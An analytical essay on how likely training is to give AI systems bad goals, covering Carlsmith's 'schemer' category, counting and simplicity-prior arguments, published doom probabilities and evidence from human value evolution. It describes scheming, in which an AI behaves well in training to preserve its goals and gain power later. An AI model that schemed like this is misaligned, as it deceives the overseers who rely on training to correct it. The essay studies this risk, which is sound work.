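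Kokotajlo expects an AI's goals to stop changing much as training goes on, partly because the AI learns to play the training game. In the selection model, an AI that understands its situation and wants to preserve its goals will produce the rewarded behaviour whatever those goals are. All such goals earn the same reward, so training can no longer favour good goals over bad ones. If this is right, the goals an AI has when it first understands its situation matter a great deal, and developers should work hardest on its values before then.

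### Carlsmith's four classes

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith sorted trained models by how their goals relate to the training process. A "training saint" wants what the reward process rewards, for its own sake. If developers reward an AI for writing working code, the saint wants the code to work. A "misgeneralized non-training-gamer" has learned some other goal, like the network that went to the corner of the maze, and makes no special effort to please the graders. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" wants the reward itself and does whatever earns it. A "schemer" behaves well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

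The classes cut across Kokotajlo's list. If an AI is a schemer, we know how it treats training but very little about what it ultimately wants. It might want to calculate digits of pi, accumulate resources or protect a principle that its developers plan to remove. In the last case, its values could leave room for humans, though it would still be deceiving them. A training saint isn't necessarily safe either, because training might reward something harmful.

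Carlsmith gave about a 25% chance that training would produce a schemer, if developers used ordinary methods to train an AI that pursues goals and understands its own situation well enough to scheme. He takes the possibility seriously partly because of a counting argument, that a great many goals would give an AI a motive to scheme. Under the selection model, such arguments have so much influence because the forecast depends on our prior beliefs about motivations that earn the same reward.

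### What the published probabilities measure

Only some published estimates are about an AI's values. The table of credences above is one example, and Carlsmith's 25% and Lifland's 10% or 20% are narrower ones:

| Who and when | What the AI would be like | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2023 | A schemer | About 25% | Ordinary training of a goal-directed AI that understands its situation |
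| Lifland, recalled in AXRP, 2026 | Means such as power and knowledge have become its main goals | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | Development broadly as in AI 2027 |

Estimates of how things will turn out depend not only on AIs' values but also on how powerful AIs become, whether anyone stops them and what they would gain by killing people. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys most of what humanity could have achieved, but people might survive one.

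In 2022, Soares estimated how good or bad the future might be. He sorted possible futures into seven bins, from a strong utopia (at least 95% of the future's potential value) to a strong dystopia (about as bad as physically possible). He gave rough odds for four scenarios, including one in which people build a superintelligence that doesn't share their values, and put the chance of a strong dystopia below 0.5% in all four. He expects a misaligned AI to produce a wasteland, with little or no conscious experience and matter arranged in patterns that nobody would care about. He was 90% confident that if people somehow built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He called his numbers unstable and off the cuff.

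These bins measure how good the whole reachable universe would be, not whether humans survive. If an AI left people flourishing on Earth and made every other galaxy worthless, Soares would count nearly all of the future's value as lost, even though the AI's values would not exclude humans.

| Who and when | Outcome | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | About 5%, raised to over 10% in 2022 | None |
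| Soares, 2022 | A future about as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% | People build a misaligned superintelligence |
| Belrose and Pope, 2023 | Human extinction caused by AI | About 1% | None |
| MIRI, 2025 | Human extinction | Over 90% | Governments don't respond soon and aggressively |
| Lifland in AXRP, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Under 50% | The AI is misaligned |

Lifland adds that many of his co-authors put the chance of extinction close to 50% when they wrote the story. Their figure and his are conditional on the AI being misaligned, so the overall chance of extinction from this cause would be lower still. MIRI's figure is far higher even though it isn't conditional on misalignment. Part of the gap must therefore come from a disagreement about what a misaligned AI would do with people. Lifland thinks it could keep them alive using very few of its resources, while MIRI expects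 it to have no reason to do so.

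## Whether possible goals can be counted

MIRI's researchers think most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Carlsmith gives a 25% chance of a schemer, an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later, partly because many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme. Both views rely on counting arguments, which treat an outcome as likely because most of the possibilities have it. Critics object that counting possibilities doesn't give a probability unless someone also estimates how likely each one is.

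### A strict version and a hazy one

Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two versions of the argument. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in a game. A model that isn't scheming will score well only if it wants gold coins, the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because it collects the coins only to get through training with its real goal intact. In that sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers would earn a high reward. Under the strict counting argument, this alone makes a schemer the probable result of gradient descent, other things equal, because every goal that fits the training gets equal weight.

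The hazy counting argument is more modest. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so unless someone can explain why training wouldn't select one, scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this argument isn't especially principled, but it influences him more than the strict version because training might favour one whole class of models over another.

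Carlsmith illustrates the problem with Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If each restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 1,000 ÷ 1,101, or about 91%. If each cuisine is equally likely, the chance is a third. If Bob loves Mexican food, neither figure is much use. Carlsmith says only that the probability should be "hefty". That seems sensible, but an argument this imprecise can't support a figure like MIRI's 90%.

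### The parallel with memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the strict argument's reasoning would also lead us to expect gradient descent to produce a network that overfits, which everyone knows is false. A network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones, like a student who has memorised the answers to last year's exam. A network has to compute something fairly specific to do well on new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them, so there are "more" networks that overfit.

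Belrose and Pope work through a case in which researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998, so there are 19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828, functions that assign an answer to every problem. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions get all of those right but differ on the rest. A function picked at random from these would get roughly 5,000 of the other 100 million problems right. The share that would get more than half right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. Yet the network learned to add numbers that weren't in its training data.

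Wider networks usually do better on new examples, but the count suggests that bigger networks should do worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the extra ones generalize badly.

Belrose and Pope show that real networks can represent the bad functions by citing an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded image classifiers for failing on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data and close to random guessing on new data. Their weights were often quite similar to those of networks that worked well. Ordinary training therefore avoids bad networks even though they are close to good ones.

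Belrose and Pope think this undermines the hazy argument too, because there once seemed to be lots of ways to overfit. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith replied that it was reasonable to expect overfitting before the evidence came in. Suppose Bob also went out one evening last week, in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and it turns out that he played golf. Guessing the cinema was sensible but wrong, and you can infer very little from the mistake about where he ate on Saturday. For the success of neural networks to count as evidence against scheming, Belrose and Pope would need to identify a property that gradient descent selects for and schemers lack. Similar behavior on training and test data isn't such a property, because a schemer can behave well on both in pursuit of the same distant goal.

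The parallel refutes the strict argument as a general rule, because a rule that is so wrong about addition can't be trusted about goals. But Carlsmith is right that success on new test problems doesn't establish what goals a model has, since an honest model and a schemer would both add correctly. The evidence is more encouraging when models extend what they learned beyond the kind of data they trained on. One commenter on the essay mentions assistants that follow instructions in many languages, although developers taught them to do so in English. This is a reason to think models often learn the pattern people intended, but it falls far short of justifying the 0.1% estimate.

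Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the pessimists' reasoning to a creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because hardly any of the possible proteins work. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than assembling them from scratch. The proteins that let us see red and green, for example, are about 96% similar, so a few changes can turn one into the other. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data and search for improvements nearby.

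This explains well how training finds networks that score highly when almost all possible networks are useless, but not which goal it will find among several that score equally highly, because the score guiding the search is the same for all of them. Gyges also treats counting as the core of MIRI's case, which is only partly fair. Yudkowsky and Soares do emphasise how large the space of minds is, but they also argue that training produces crude drives that match the developers' aim only for a while. That is a claim about how training works, and it has to be judged separately.

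### When equal probabilities are reasonable

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule works for the faces of a die only because manufacturers make dice that land on each face equally often. Applied to the angle at which a die comes to rest, the rule would imply that dice regularly balance on their corners. Applied to whether or not something will happen, it would give every event a 50% chance.

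Carlsmith points out that we need something like the principle. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and you know nothing else, you shouldn't be at all confident that it's Mortimer Snodgrass. A probability of around one in a thousand seems about right, even though nobody designed the town as a lottery. Belrose and Pope don't explain why spreading probability evenly is sensible here but a mistake when applied to goals.

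The town is an easy case partly because there is an obvious unit to count. In a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox, several units are equally natural. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle with a radius of 1, and someone draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| How you pick the chord | When it is longer than the side | Probability |
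|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The second point must fall on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. | 1/3 |
| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | The sides of the triangle are 1/2 from the centre, so the point must be on the inner half of the radius. | 1/2 |
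| Pick a random point anywhere inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint | The point must fall inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has (1/2)² of the area. | 1/4 |

Each method spreads probability evenly over its own possibilities, and each calculation is correct. "A random chord" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to pick one.

In May 2026, a contributor to LessWrong argued that "a random goal" has the same defect. People who count goals reduce very complicated minds to points in a simpler space, and the proportions they find depend on how they make that reduction, much as Greenland looks nearly as large as Africa on some maps. The contributor concluded that optimists and pessimists alike should be deeply uncertain about what a future AI would want.

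A commenter replied that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any method, so the choice of method hardly matters. Of all the possible weight settings of a gigantic network, the commenter argued, a tiny fraction would produce a superintelligence, and only a tiny fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly. To make friendly ones common, you would have to build a lot of very specific information into the probabilities. Another commenter similarly replied to Belrose and Pope that most goals differ from human values under every reasonable measure.

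The contributor answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution still produces clever animals with legs, because legs are useful. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, an opponent of counting arguments similarly asked why the rarity of good outcomes doesn't rule out networks that recognize images or synthesize speech, since these are also extremely rare among possible networks.

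Bertrand's paradox does show that there is no neutral way to spread probability over goals. But its three answers about the chord are within a factor of two of each other, and it gives no reason to think that friendly goals would be common under some natural measure. The commenter is probably right that they are rare among networks with random weights. That doesn't matter very much, because training supplies an enormous amount of specific information. Networks that can add are also extremely rare among random ones, but training can produce them. The commenter accepted that the main task is to find out what training does. The commenter guessed that the chance of friendly goals rises from practically zero for a random network to about 20% after pre-training and perhaps 50% after post-training, and described these as the first numbers that came to mind.

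There is more hope of an answer for goals than for chords. Developers use a particular training method on particular data, so there is a fact about how often that method would produce an AI with a given goal, even if nobody knows it yet. The chord puzzle has no right answer because nobody has specified how to draw the chord.

### Whether there is a goal to count

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the principle of indifference can be saved by applying it only to whatever explains everything else. If one thing causes another, you spread your probability evenly over the possible causes and then work out what follows for the effects. Belrose and Pope don't accept this, but they suspect that many people who worry about scheming rely on something similar. If an AI had a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursued whatever was in the slot, the goal would explain the behaviour. You could then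 count goals without counting behaviours, and the parallel with overfitting would fail.

In "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope doubt that training produces a "goal slot", a separate part of the network that holds a goal for a general-purpose reasoning engine to pursue. They argue that an engine able to serve any goal would need much knowledge that is useless for the goal it actually has, and that networks trained as a whole for one task usually outperform systems assembled from reusable parts. They think a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that a "goal" is a short description people give of the resulting behaviour.

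Even a system with an explicit objective inside it might not pursue that objective generally. One proposed example is a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a second program picks the one it rates as least likely to end in a malpractice suit. As the model proposes more plans, the planner will find ones that happen to fool the second program, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. It won't eventually start blackmailing the managers into cancelling all surgery.

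Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same number, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor took this to be a serious problem for Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope take it to show that the frog has no precise inner aim, and they think it is aimed at the right thing in every sense that matters if it eats well in the situations it is likely to meet.

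In its pond, it makes no practical difference whether a frog snaps at dots or at flies, because the dots it sees there are flies. It makes a great deal of difference if somebody flicks pellets past the frog. The situations that matter most with a powerful AI, such as a real chance to take control, may be about as unfamiliar to it as pellets are to the frog. We can ask what the AI would do in those situations without assuming that it has a "goal slot", a separate internal part that holds its goal.

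Carlsmith adds that goals plainly explain some human behaviour. Someone buys a plane ticket because she wants to be in New York and knows the flight will get her there. An AI that planned like this would have a goal in a fairly ordinary sense. He agrees that if AIs have goals only in a much thinner sense, scheming becomes a far stranger hypothesis, and he thinks it quite likely that their goals will be messy and hard to separate from their abilities. So doubts about inner goals are a reason to lower the probability of scheming, especially for systems that don't plan far ahead. They are a weaker reason to lower it for AIs that developers train to carry out long projects.

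### Counting programs, and the simplicity prior

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments himself, objected instead to Belrose and Pope counting functions, meaning complete lists that match each problem to an answer. He thinks one should count the ways of implementing each function, and that this removes the false prediction about overfitting.

Suppose every program is exactly 100 bits (ones and zeros) long. A rule for addition takes 20 bits, and the program ignores the other 80, so 2^80 programs contain the rule. A table of memorised answers takes 60 bits, and the remaining 40 specify answers to new problems, so 2^40 programs memorise. If each of those gives different answers, they compute about a trillion different functions, while all the programs with the rule compute the same one. But the programs that add outnumber those that memorise by about a trillion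 to one, so a program picked at random from those that fit the training data will almost certainly add correctly.

The rule wins because it is short. A simplicity prior generalises this by giving each goal g a starting probability

P(g) ∝ 2^(−K(g))

where K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest description of g, and ∝ means "is proportional to". One way to see where the formula comes from is to imagine writing descriptions by flipping a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular description of 3 bits is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 2^(−3). Each extra bit halves the probability.

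Training is then evidence about which goal the AI has. If D is the AI's behaviour in training, Bayes' rule gives the odds between two goals as

P(g₁ | D) ÷ P(g₂ | D) = [P(D | g₁) ÷ P(D | g₂)] × [P(g₁) ÷ P(g₂)]

The first bracket compares how well the two goals predict the AI's behaviour, and the second is the odds before training. If both goals predict the behaviour equally well, the first bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. A goal with a description 10 bits shorter starts out 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as the other, and remains so after any amount of training that fails to distinguish the two. Developers can change these odds only by finding situations in which the goals lead to different behaviour. If the goal with the longer description predicts what the AI does twice as well in each of ten independent situations, the odds become even.

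Byrnes thinks scheming causes trouble here, because all the goals that motivate scheming predict the training behaviour equally well. He also argues that counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent, because a shorter description leaves more bits free to take any value. If "helpfulness" is one entry in a long list of possible goals, you could say that many more entries aren't helpfulness, or that "pick any entry" is a shorter instruction than "pick helpfulness". He grants that if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom.

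### How simplicity depends on the language

The length of a description depends on the language you write it in. Suppose that in a language designed for geometry, "maximise symmetry" takes 20 bits and "make human lives go well" takes 200, because every idea in it has to be spelled out in terms of shapes. Symmetry then starts out 2^180 (more than 10^54) times as likely. In a language that has a 14-bit word for each of 16,384 concepts, including symmetry and human wellbeing, the two goals start out equally likely.

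Mathematicians have a partial answer to this problem. You can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages by adding a translation program of fixed length, so the choice of language changes each K(g) by no more than a fixed number of bits. Given enough data, people who start from different languages will eventually make similar predictions. But training data can't shift the odds between goals that predict all of it equally well, so the arbitrary choice of language affects the final odds between those goals as much as the starting odds. No general method exists for calculating K(g) either, so even people who agreed on a language would have to guess its value.

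For a trained network, the most relevant language is probably its own stock of concepts. Carlsmith estimates how much of its capacity such a network would need for a complicated goal. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of its capacity to represent concepts as complicated as honesty, and has at least 10,000 of them, then representing honesty takes at most a millionth of its capacity. Any model that understands its situation needs this concept anyway, so making honesty a goal takes extra capacity only to connect the concept to the model's decisions. Carlsmith thinks this extra amount could be extremely small.

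This is a good answer to anyone who says human values are too complicated for training to find. But as Carlsmith recognises, it doesn't fully refute the simplicity argument. Some concepts may be slightly easier to connect than others, and schemers could have so many different goals that one of them could be the easiest. Under the formula above, a goal that was even 10 bits simpler would be much more likely. But nobody knows whether gradient descent halves a goal's chances for each extra bit, and if it doesn't, such a small difference might not matter in a network with a trillion parameters.

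Carlsmith also doubts that schemers will have extremely simple goals unrelated to anything in their training, which some simplicity arguments seem to predict. If goals that mattered in training are easier to adopt, the developers' intended goal should be easy to adopt too, since training centres on it.

A short program can also take a long time to run, and an AI has only so much computation for each answer. Carlsmith suspects that the extra reasoning a schemer has to do outweighs the advantage of its simpler goals, so a direct comparison would favour models that don't scheme. He thinks a schemer would most likely arise because training happened to produce a suitable goal early and then didn't remove it. That argument depends on the path training takes and has little to do with counting or simplicity.

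### What networks favour in practice

Researchers can try to measure the prior that neural networks have instead of choosing one. Before training, developers set a network's weights at random, and some behaviours result from far more of the possible settings than others. According to the volume hypothesis, training mostly produces good networks because simple functions that work on new data occupy far more of the space of possible weights than other functions, and gradient descent tends to find the larger regions.

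Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a way to estimate the size of these regions. They start from a trained network's weights and move in a random direction until the network's behaviour changes by more than a small fixed amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume of the region in which the network behaves almost the same. That volume gives the probability of getting such a network by setting the weights at random, without training. For Pythia 31M, a very small language model, they estimate this probability at 1 in 10^360,000,000.

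A network's rarity is weak evidence about whether training will find it. Training produced Pythia 31M, even though networks like it are rare.

Scherlis and Belrose also tested poisoned image classifiers like Goldstein's. As the volume hypothesis predicts, a poisoned network occupied a smaller region than a normal one. They could detect the difference using ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope that such methods might eventually help expose scheming or other hidden behaviour.

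Current measurements are far too rough to compare goals. A probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000 corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits. To detect a 10-bit advantage for one goal over another, the method would have to be accurate to about one part in 120 million. The simplest form of Scherlis and Belrose's estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Their improved version does better, but they say it is still unclear how close it comes to the true value.

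Other studies also suggest that networks favour simple functions. Chiang and colleagues found that, on very simple tasks, guessing weights at random until a network fits the training data produces networks that generalise about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random weights already compute very simple functions. Mingard and colleagues argue that gradient descent behaves much as if it picked at random from all the networks that fit the data. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of this idea is probably false for real networks, though they endorse weaker forms.

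These results support Belrose and Pope's claim that training is strongly biased toward some functions over others, and help explain why it doesn't usually overfit. Their implications for scheming are less clear. Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. But language models already handle cases like this. Adding the word "not" to a question can reverse the right answer, and a good model reverses its answer too. A bias toward smooth functions makes sudden changes of behaviour harder to learn, but training can overcome it when the change is useful.

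Repeated training runs also show that the data don't fully determine what a network learns. *Scheming AIs* mentions an experiment in which researchers trained several copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same dataset, and the copies sometimes behaved very differently on new kinds of examples. If goals vary similarly between runs, the probability of a goal is roughly how often it turns up when developers repeat the training. Researchers could estimate this frequency for small models by training many copies and testing each in unfamiliar situations, as long as the copies weren't capable enough to hide their goals.

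## How values changed from Homo erectus to modern humans

Human evolution happened only once, and researchers can't rerun it the way they can retrain a small network many times to see how often it ends up with a given goal. Optimists and pessimists about AI both draw on human evolution anyway, so it helps to know which parts of the story palaeoanthropologists, primatologists and historians have good evidence for and which are guesswork.

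Because values don't fossilise, researchers infer them from tools, hearths and bones, and by comparing living apes with people who live by hunting and gathering. The same evidence often fits very different explanations. Near Ileret in Kenya, a group of more than 20 Homo erectus, probably all male, left footprints. They may have been hunting together, or patrolling a border against their neighbours as chimpanzees do. In East Asia, skullcaps of Homo erectus usually turn up without the rest of the skull, and scholars once took this as evidence of headhunting and cannibalism. Most now think natural processes destroyed the other bones.

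Hearths, which might suggest shared meals and long evenings together, became common only 300,000 to 400,000 years ago. Living apes are an ambiguous guide. Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally close relatives of ours, yet male chimpanzees routinely bully females, while female bonobos band together to stop males who try. Today's hunter-gatherers have modern brains and languages, so they can't show us directly how Homo erectus lived.

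### The time involved

Homo erectus was the first human species with a body and gait much like ours. The oldest known skull, from South Africa, is about two million years old. The latest fossils, from Ngandong in Java, are 108,000 to 117,000 years old, according to *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader's Cave)*. Some populations evolved into later humans, including our ancestors, while others changed little.

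| Starting point | Years ago | Generations of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Early Homo erectus | 1.9 million | 76,000 |
| Oldest known Homo sapiens | 315,000 | 12,600 |
| Beginnings of farming | About 12,000 | About 480 |
| Britain's law to abolish slavery in most of its empire | 193 | About 8 |

The first figure is probably too low, because Homo erectus seems to have grown up faster than we do. At 20 years per generation, it would be 95,000.

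Modern human brains average about 1,240 cubic centimetres and chimpanzee brains about 375, according to Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020) in *Human Social Evolution*. Brain size varied widely in Homo erectus, from 546 cubic centimetres in one skull from Dmanisi in Georgia to 1,251 in a late one from Java, slightly more than the modern average. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives 804 to 900 cubic centimetres for three East African skulls about 1.6 million years old, but notes that fossils from this group differ too much for a single average to be meaningful.

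Brain growth wasn't steady either. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) finds that brains in our lineage grew between 2 and 1.5 million years ago, stayed about the same size for the next 800,000 years, and then grew again until about 10,000 years ago. But brain size is a poor guide to values, since a bigger brain might bring new wants or only a better ability to satisfy the old ones.

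### What probably stayed the same

If humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all have a trait, the simplest explanation is that they inherited it from their common ancestor, which lived roughly seven million years ago. Homo erectus would then have had it too.

Care for the young is older than Homo erectus. Ape mothers nurse and protect their infants for years, and chimpanzees and bonobos sometimes adopt infants that aren't their own. Fear of pain is much older than apes. Concern with status is probably old too, since most primates that live in groups with several males and females have dominance hierarchies.

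Attachment to one's own group and hostility to other groups look just as old. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, notes that chimpanzees and mobile hunter-gatherers die in conflicts between groups at rates of the same order of magnitude.

The same desire can lead to very different behaviour. An alpha chimpanzee wins his rank by beating other males one on one. A male bonobo usually owes his rank to his mother's support, and human leaders need allies, whether they win those allies by force or by following their society's rules. So the desire for status may have persisted for two million years while the ways of getting it changed greatly.

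### Sharing food and caring for the weak

Wild chimpanzees and bonobos share some food, but adults get only a small part of their diet this way. When food has already been processed, primatologists have recorded adults letting other adults take it out of their mouths, but nothing closer to sharing. Hunter-gatherers share far more, and often feed people who can't feed themselves. Our ancestors must have started to do this at some point in the last few million years, and one fossil might show that they started very early.

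The fossil is the skull and jaw of someone who lived at Dmanisi about 1.77 million years ago and had lost all but one tooth. Much of the bone around the missing teeth had disappeared, which takes years, so this person must have lived for a long time unable to chew properly. Lordkipanidze, Vekua and colleagues (2005) wrote in *The earliest toothless hominin skull* that the find raises questions about how early humans got their food. In a passage that Sapiens reprints, they suggest that the person may have eaten soft foods such as marrow and brain, or had more help than non-human primates could give, or both.

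*The early hunting dog from Dmanisi with comments on the social behaviour* (2021) argues more confidently that the person probably relied on the family group to survive, and that care for the elderly may be at least two million years old.

But a year earlier, *A toothless bonobo skull challenges the notion of alternative subsistence strategies* (Surbeck 2020) had described a wild bonobo named Sting who also lived for a long time without teeth. Researchers and local trackers followed Sting's group of 45 bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo every day from March 2016 until he died in December 2018. He was the lowest-ranking adult male, and others attacked or threatened him 28 times. The observers saw bonobos share food 62 times, and Sting was never involved. His group ate mostly fruit, stems and leaves from the forest, and nobody saw its members raid crops for softer food. When Surbeck's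 team dug up his skeleton, it had no teeth and almost none of the bone that had held them.

The observations of Sting are weaker evidence than they sound, because he was present in only 5.3% of the hourly counts. If he came and went at random, he would have been around for only about three of the 62 occasions. Another bonobo might have fed him when no observer was there. Still, he spent most of his time on the edge of the group and the others picked on him, so it doesn't look like they were keeping him alive. Surbeck acknowledges that nobody knows whether a bonobo's diet needs more or less chewing than the food at Dmanisi did.

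Toothless human skulls also turn up partly because humans live long enough to lose their teeth. Gilmore (2013), in *A comparison of antemortem tooth loss in human hunter‐gatherers and non‐human catarrhines*, found that hunter-gatherers lose more teeth during life than chimpanzees, orangutans and baboons. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees disappears after adjusting for humans' longer lives. Gilmore doesn't rule out that behaviour contributes to the rest.

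The Dmanisi skull is compatible with care but doesn't establish it. Surbeck thinks better evidence comes from fossils of people who apparently had serious problems with movement or thinking. The earliest of these people lived more than 500,000 years ago. Primatologists don't know of similar cases among other primates. If these people did depend on others, people have given the weak long-term care for at least 20,000 generations, and may have begun well before that.

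### Help with raising children

A chimpanzee mother does nearly all the work of raising her infant, and usually doesn't have another until the first can find its own food. Women in hunter-gatherer societies have babies closer together, and their children depend on adults for much longer. A mother with a baby, a toddler and a seven-year-old can't easily feed all of them and herself, but grandmothers, fathers, older children and neighbours help.

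According to the cooperative breeding hypothesis, which the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy did most to develop, sharing childcare changed what people wanted. Babies who were good at engaging several adults would have got more food and attention, so evolution would have favoured an interest in what others think and feel. Adults would have become readier to give food away, at first to children and later to others. On this account, human generosity could have evolved because sharing helped the sharers' own relatives survive.

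It is hard to say when our ancestors began raising children together. Some supporters of this idea think earlier species such as Homo erectus already did. But an infant skull from Java suggests that the brain of Homo erectus grew at a pace closer to an ape's than to ours, and Popular Science's *These 1.77-million-year-old teeth could help demystify human childhoods* reports signs of early maturity in teeth from Dmanisi. If childhoods were shorter, parents would have needed less help, though it would still have been useful.

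Wrangham raises a different objection. People who raise children together need to get along, but he doesn't think that need explains what stopped violent men from taking what they wanted. And if earlier human species also bred cooperatively, cooperative breeding can't explain a change that he thinks happened only in Homo sapiens.

### Whether humans tamed themselves

That change is a decline in what Wrangham calls reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation. He distinguishes it from proactive aggression, or planned violence, to which humans are highly prone. He estimates that aggressive conflict within human groups occurs at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the rate among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. Nobody knows how often Homo erectus fought, and he admits that comparisons with extinct species are speculative.

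Wrangham thinks humans domesticated themselves. Domesticated mammals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller brains than their wild relatives, and their males and females differ less. Homo sapiens differs from earlier humans in similar ways, although our brains didn't start to shrink until near the end of the last ice age. The oldest known fossils of our species, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, already have short faces, small teeth and reduced brow ridges, so Wrangham infers that selection against reactive aggression started a little over 300,000 years ago.

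Breeders selected domestic animals, so Wrangham has to explain what selected humans. In most primates that live in large groups, males who win fights father more offspring than their rivals. Wrangham reviews nine proposals for what ended this pattern in our species. One is that females preferred gentler males, but in chimpanzees and some baboons aggressive males can force females to mate regardless of preference. Another is that groups with less infighting won more wars, but human societies with more war also tend to have more violence between individuals. A third is that weapons made it safer to kill a strong man, but weapons are probably too old to explain a change that happened only in Homo sapiens.

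He attributes the change to language, which let weaker men agree to kill a bully together and take him by surprise. Among mobile hunter-gatherers, coalitions of men still restrain anyone who tries to dominate the rest, and kill him if milder measures fail. If quick-tempered men died young for thousands of generations, their temperament would have become rarer.

The same practice could have helped create norms enforced by third parties, who punish wrongs done to others. *Honor in the Wild* cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's view that our ancestors ostracised or executed cheats as well as bullies. But the men who gang up on a bully are often his victims, so they may be protecting themselves more than upholding a rule. The practice is also an odd way for humans to have become gentler, because it requires them to be good at planning killings.

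Critics dispute several parts of this account, including whether domestication produces a standard set of traits. Much of the evidence for such a set comes from an experiment that Dmitri Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut began in Siberia in 1959. They tested young foxes by putting a gloved hand into their cages, and bred from roughly the tamest 10% in each generation. Several generations later the foxes sought out human company, and some had floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts.

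*Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports Lord and colleagues' objection that the foxes came from fur farms and that the founders already had some of these traits. Defenders reply that people had already bred those foxes in captivity for decades, so finding the traits in them is hardly evidence that the traits don't go together. But *The neural crest cell hypothesis* points out that domestication doesn't change every species in the same direction.

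Diet may also explain our small teeth and faces. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (Ekström, Gärdenfors and colleagues, 2025) links the shrinking of human jaws to food that people had cut up, pounded or cooked. People who ate this food didn't need strong jaws, so their jaws could have shrunk without them becoming any gentler.

Shilton and colleagues think humans resemble other highly social mammals more than they resemble domestic ones. Dogs have smaller brains than wolves, but human brains grew through most of our history. The researchers propose that evolution favoured the ability to control emotions, first as early humans learned to communicate through mime and music, and later as they learned to talk. On this view, people can both hold back their anger and work it up when their society expects them to, as before a battle.

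The two accounts have different implications for how values changed. If Wrangham is right, people became less inclined to lash out, whereas if Shilton and colleagues are right, that inclination may have changed little and people got better at controlling it. Both could be partly true. The low rate of fighting within human groups is much better established than any explanation of it. Wrangham acknowledges that the timing of language is speculative and that his hypothesis is hard to test.

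### Faster changes through culture

Morals have changed too quickly in the last few thousand years for genetic evolution to explain most of the change. After people took up farming, hierarchies became more rigid, states grew and slavery became common. Ben Garfinkel argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody chose these developments and that changes in values didn't drive them. People's values largely followed changes in technology and the economy. He guesses that without those technological and economic changes, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC.

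As a counterexample, a commenter pointed out to Garfinkel that for centuries far more people have been vegetarian in India than in China, including the parts of southern China with a similar climate and crops. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can last a long time and matter a lot, but he still expects technology to matter more over very long periods.

Some societies also developed impartial moral rules, which protect people whether or not they are relatives or allies. In China in the fifth century BC, Mozi taught that people should care about other families as they do about their own. The Stoics thought all human beings belonged to one community, and Buddhists extended compassion to animals. These ideas spread widely, but most of the societies that held them continued to practise slavery.

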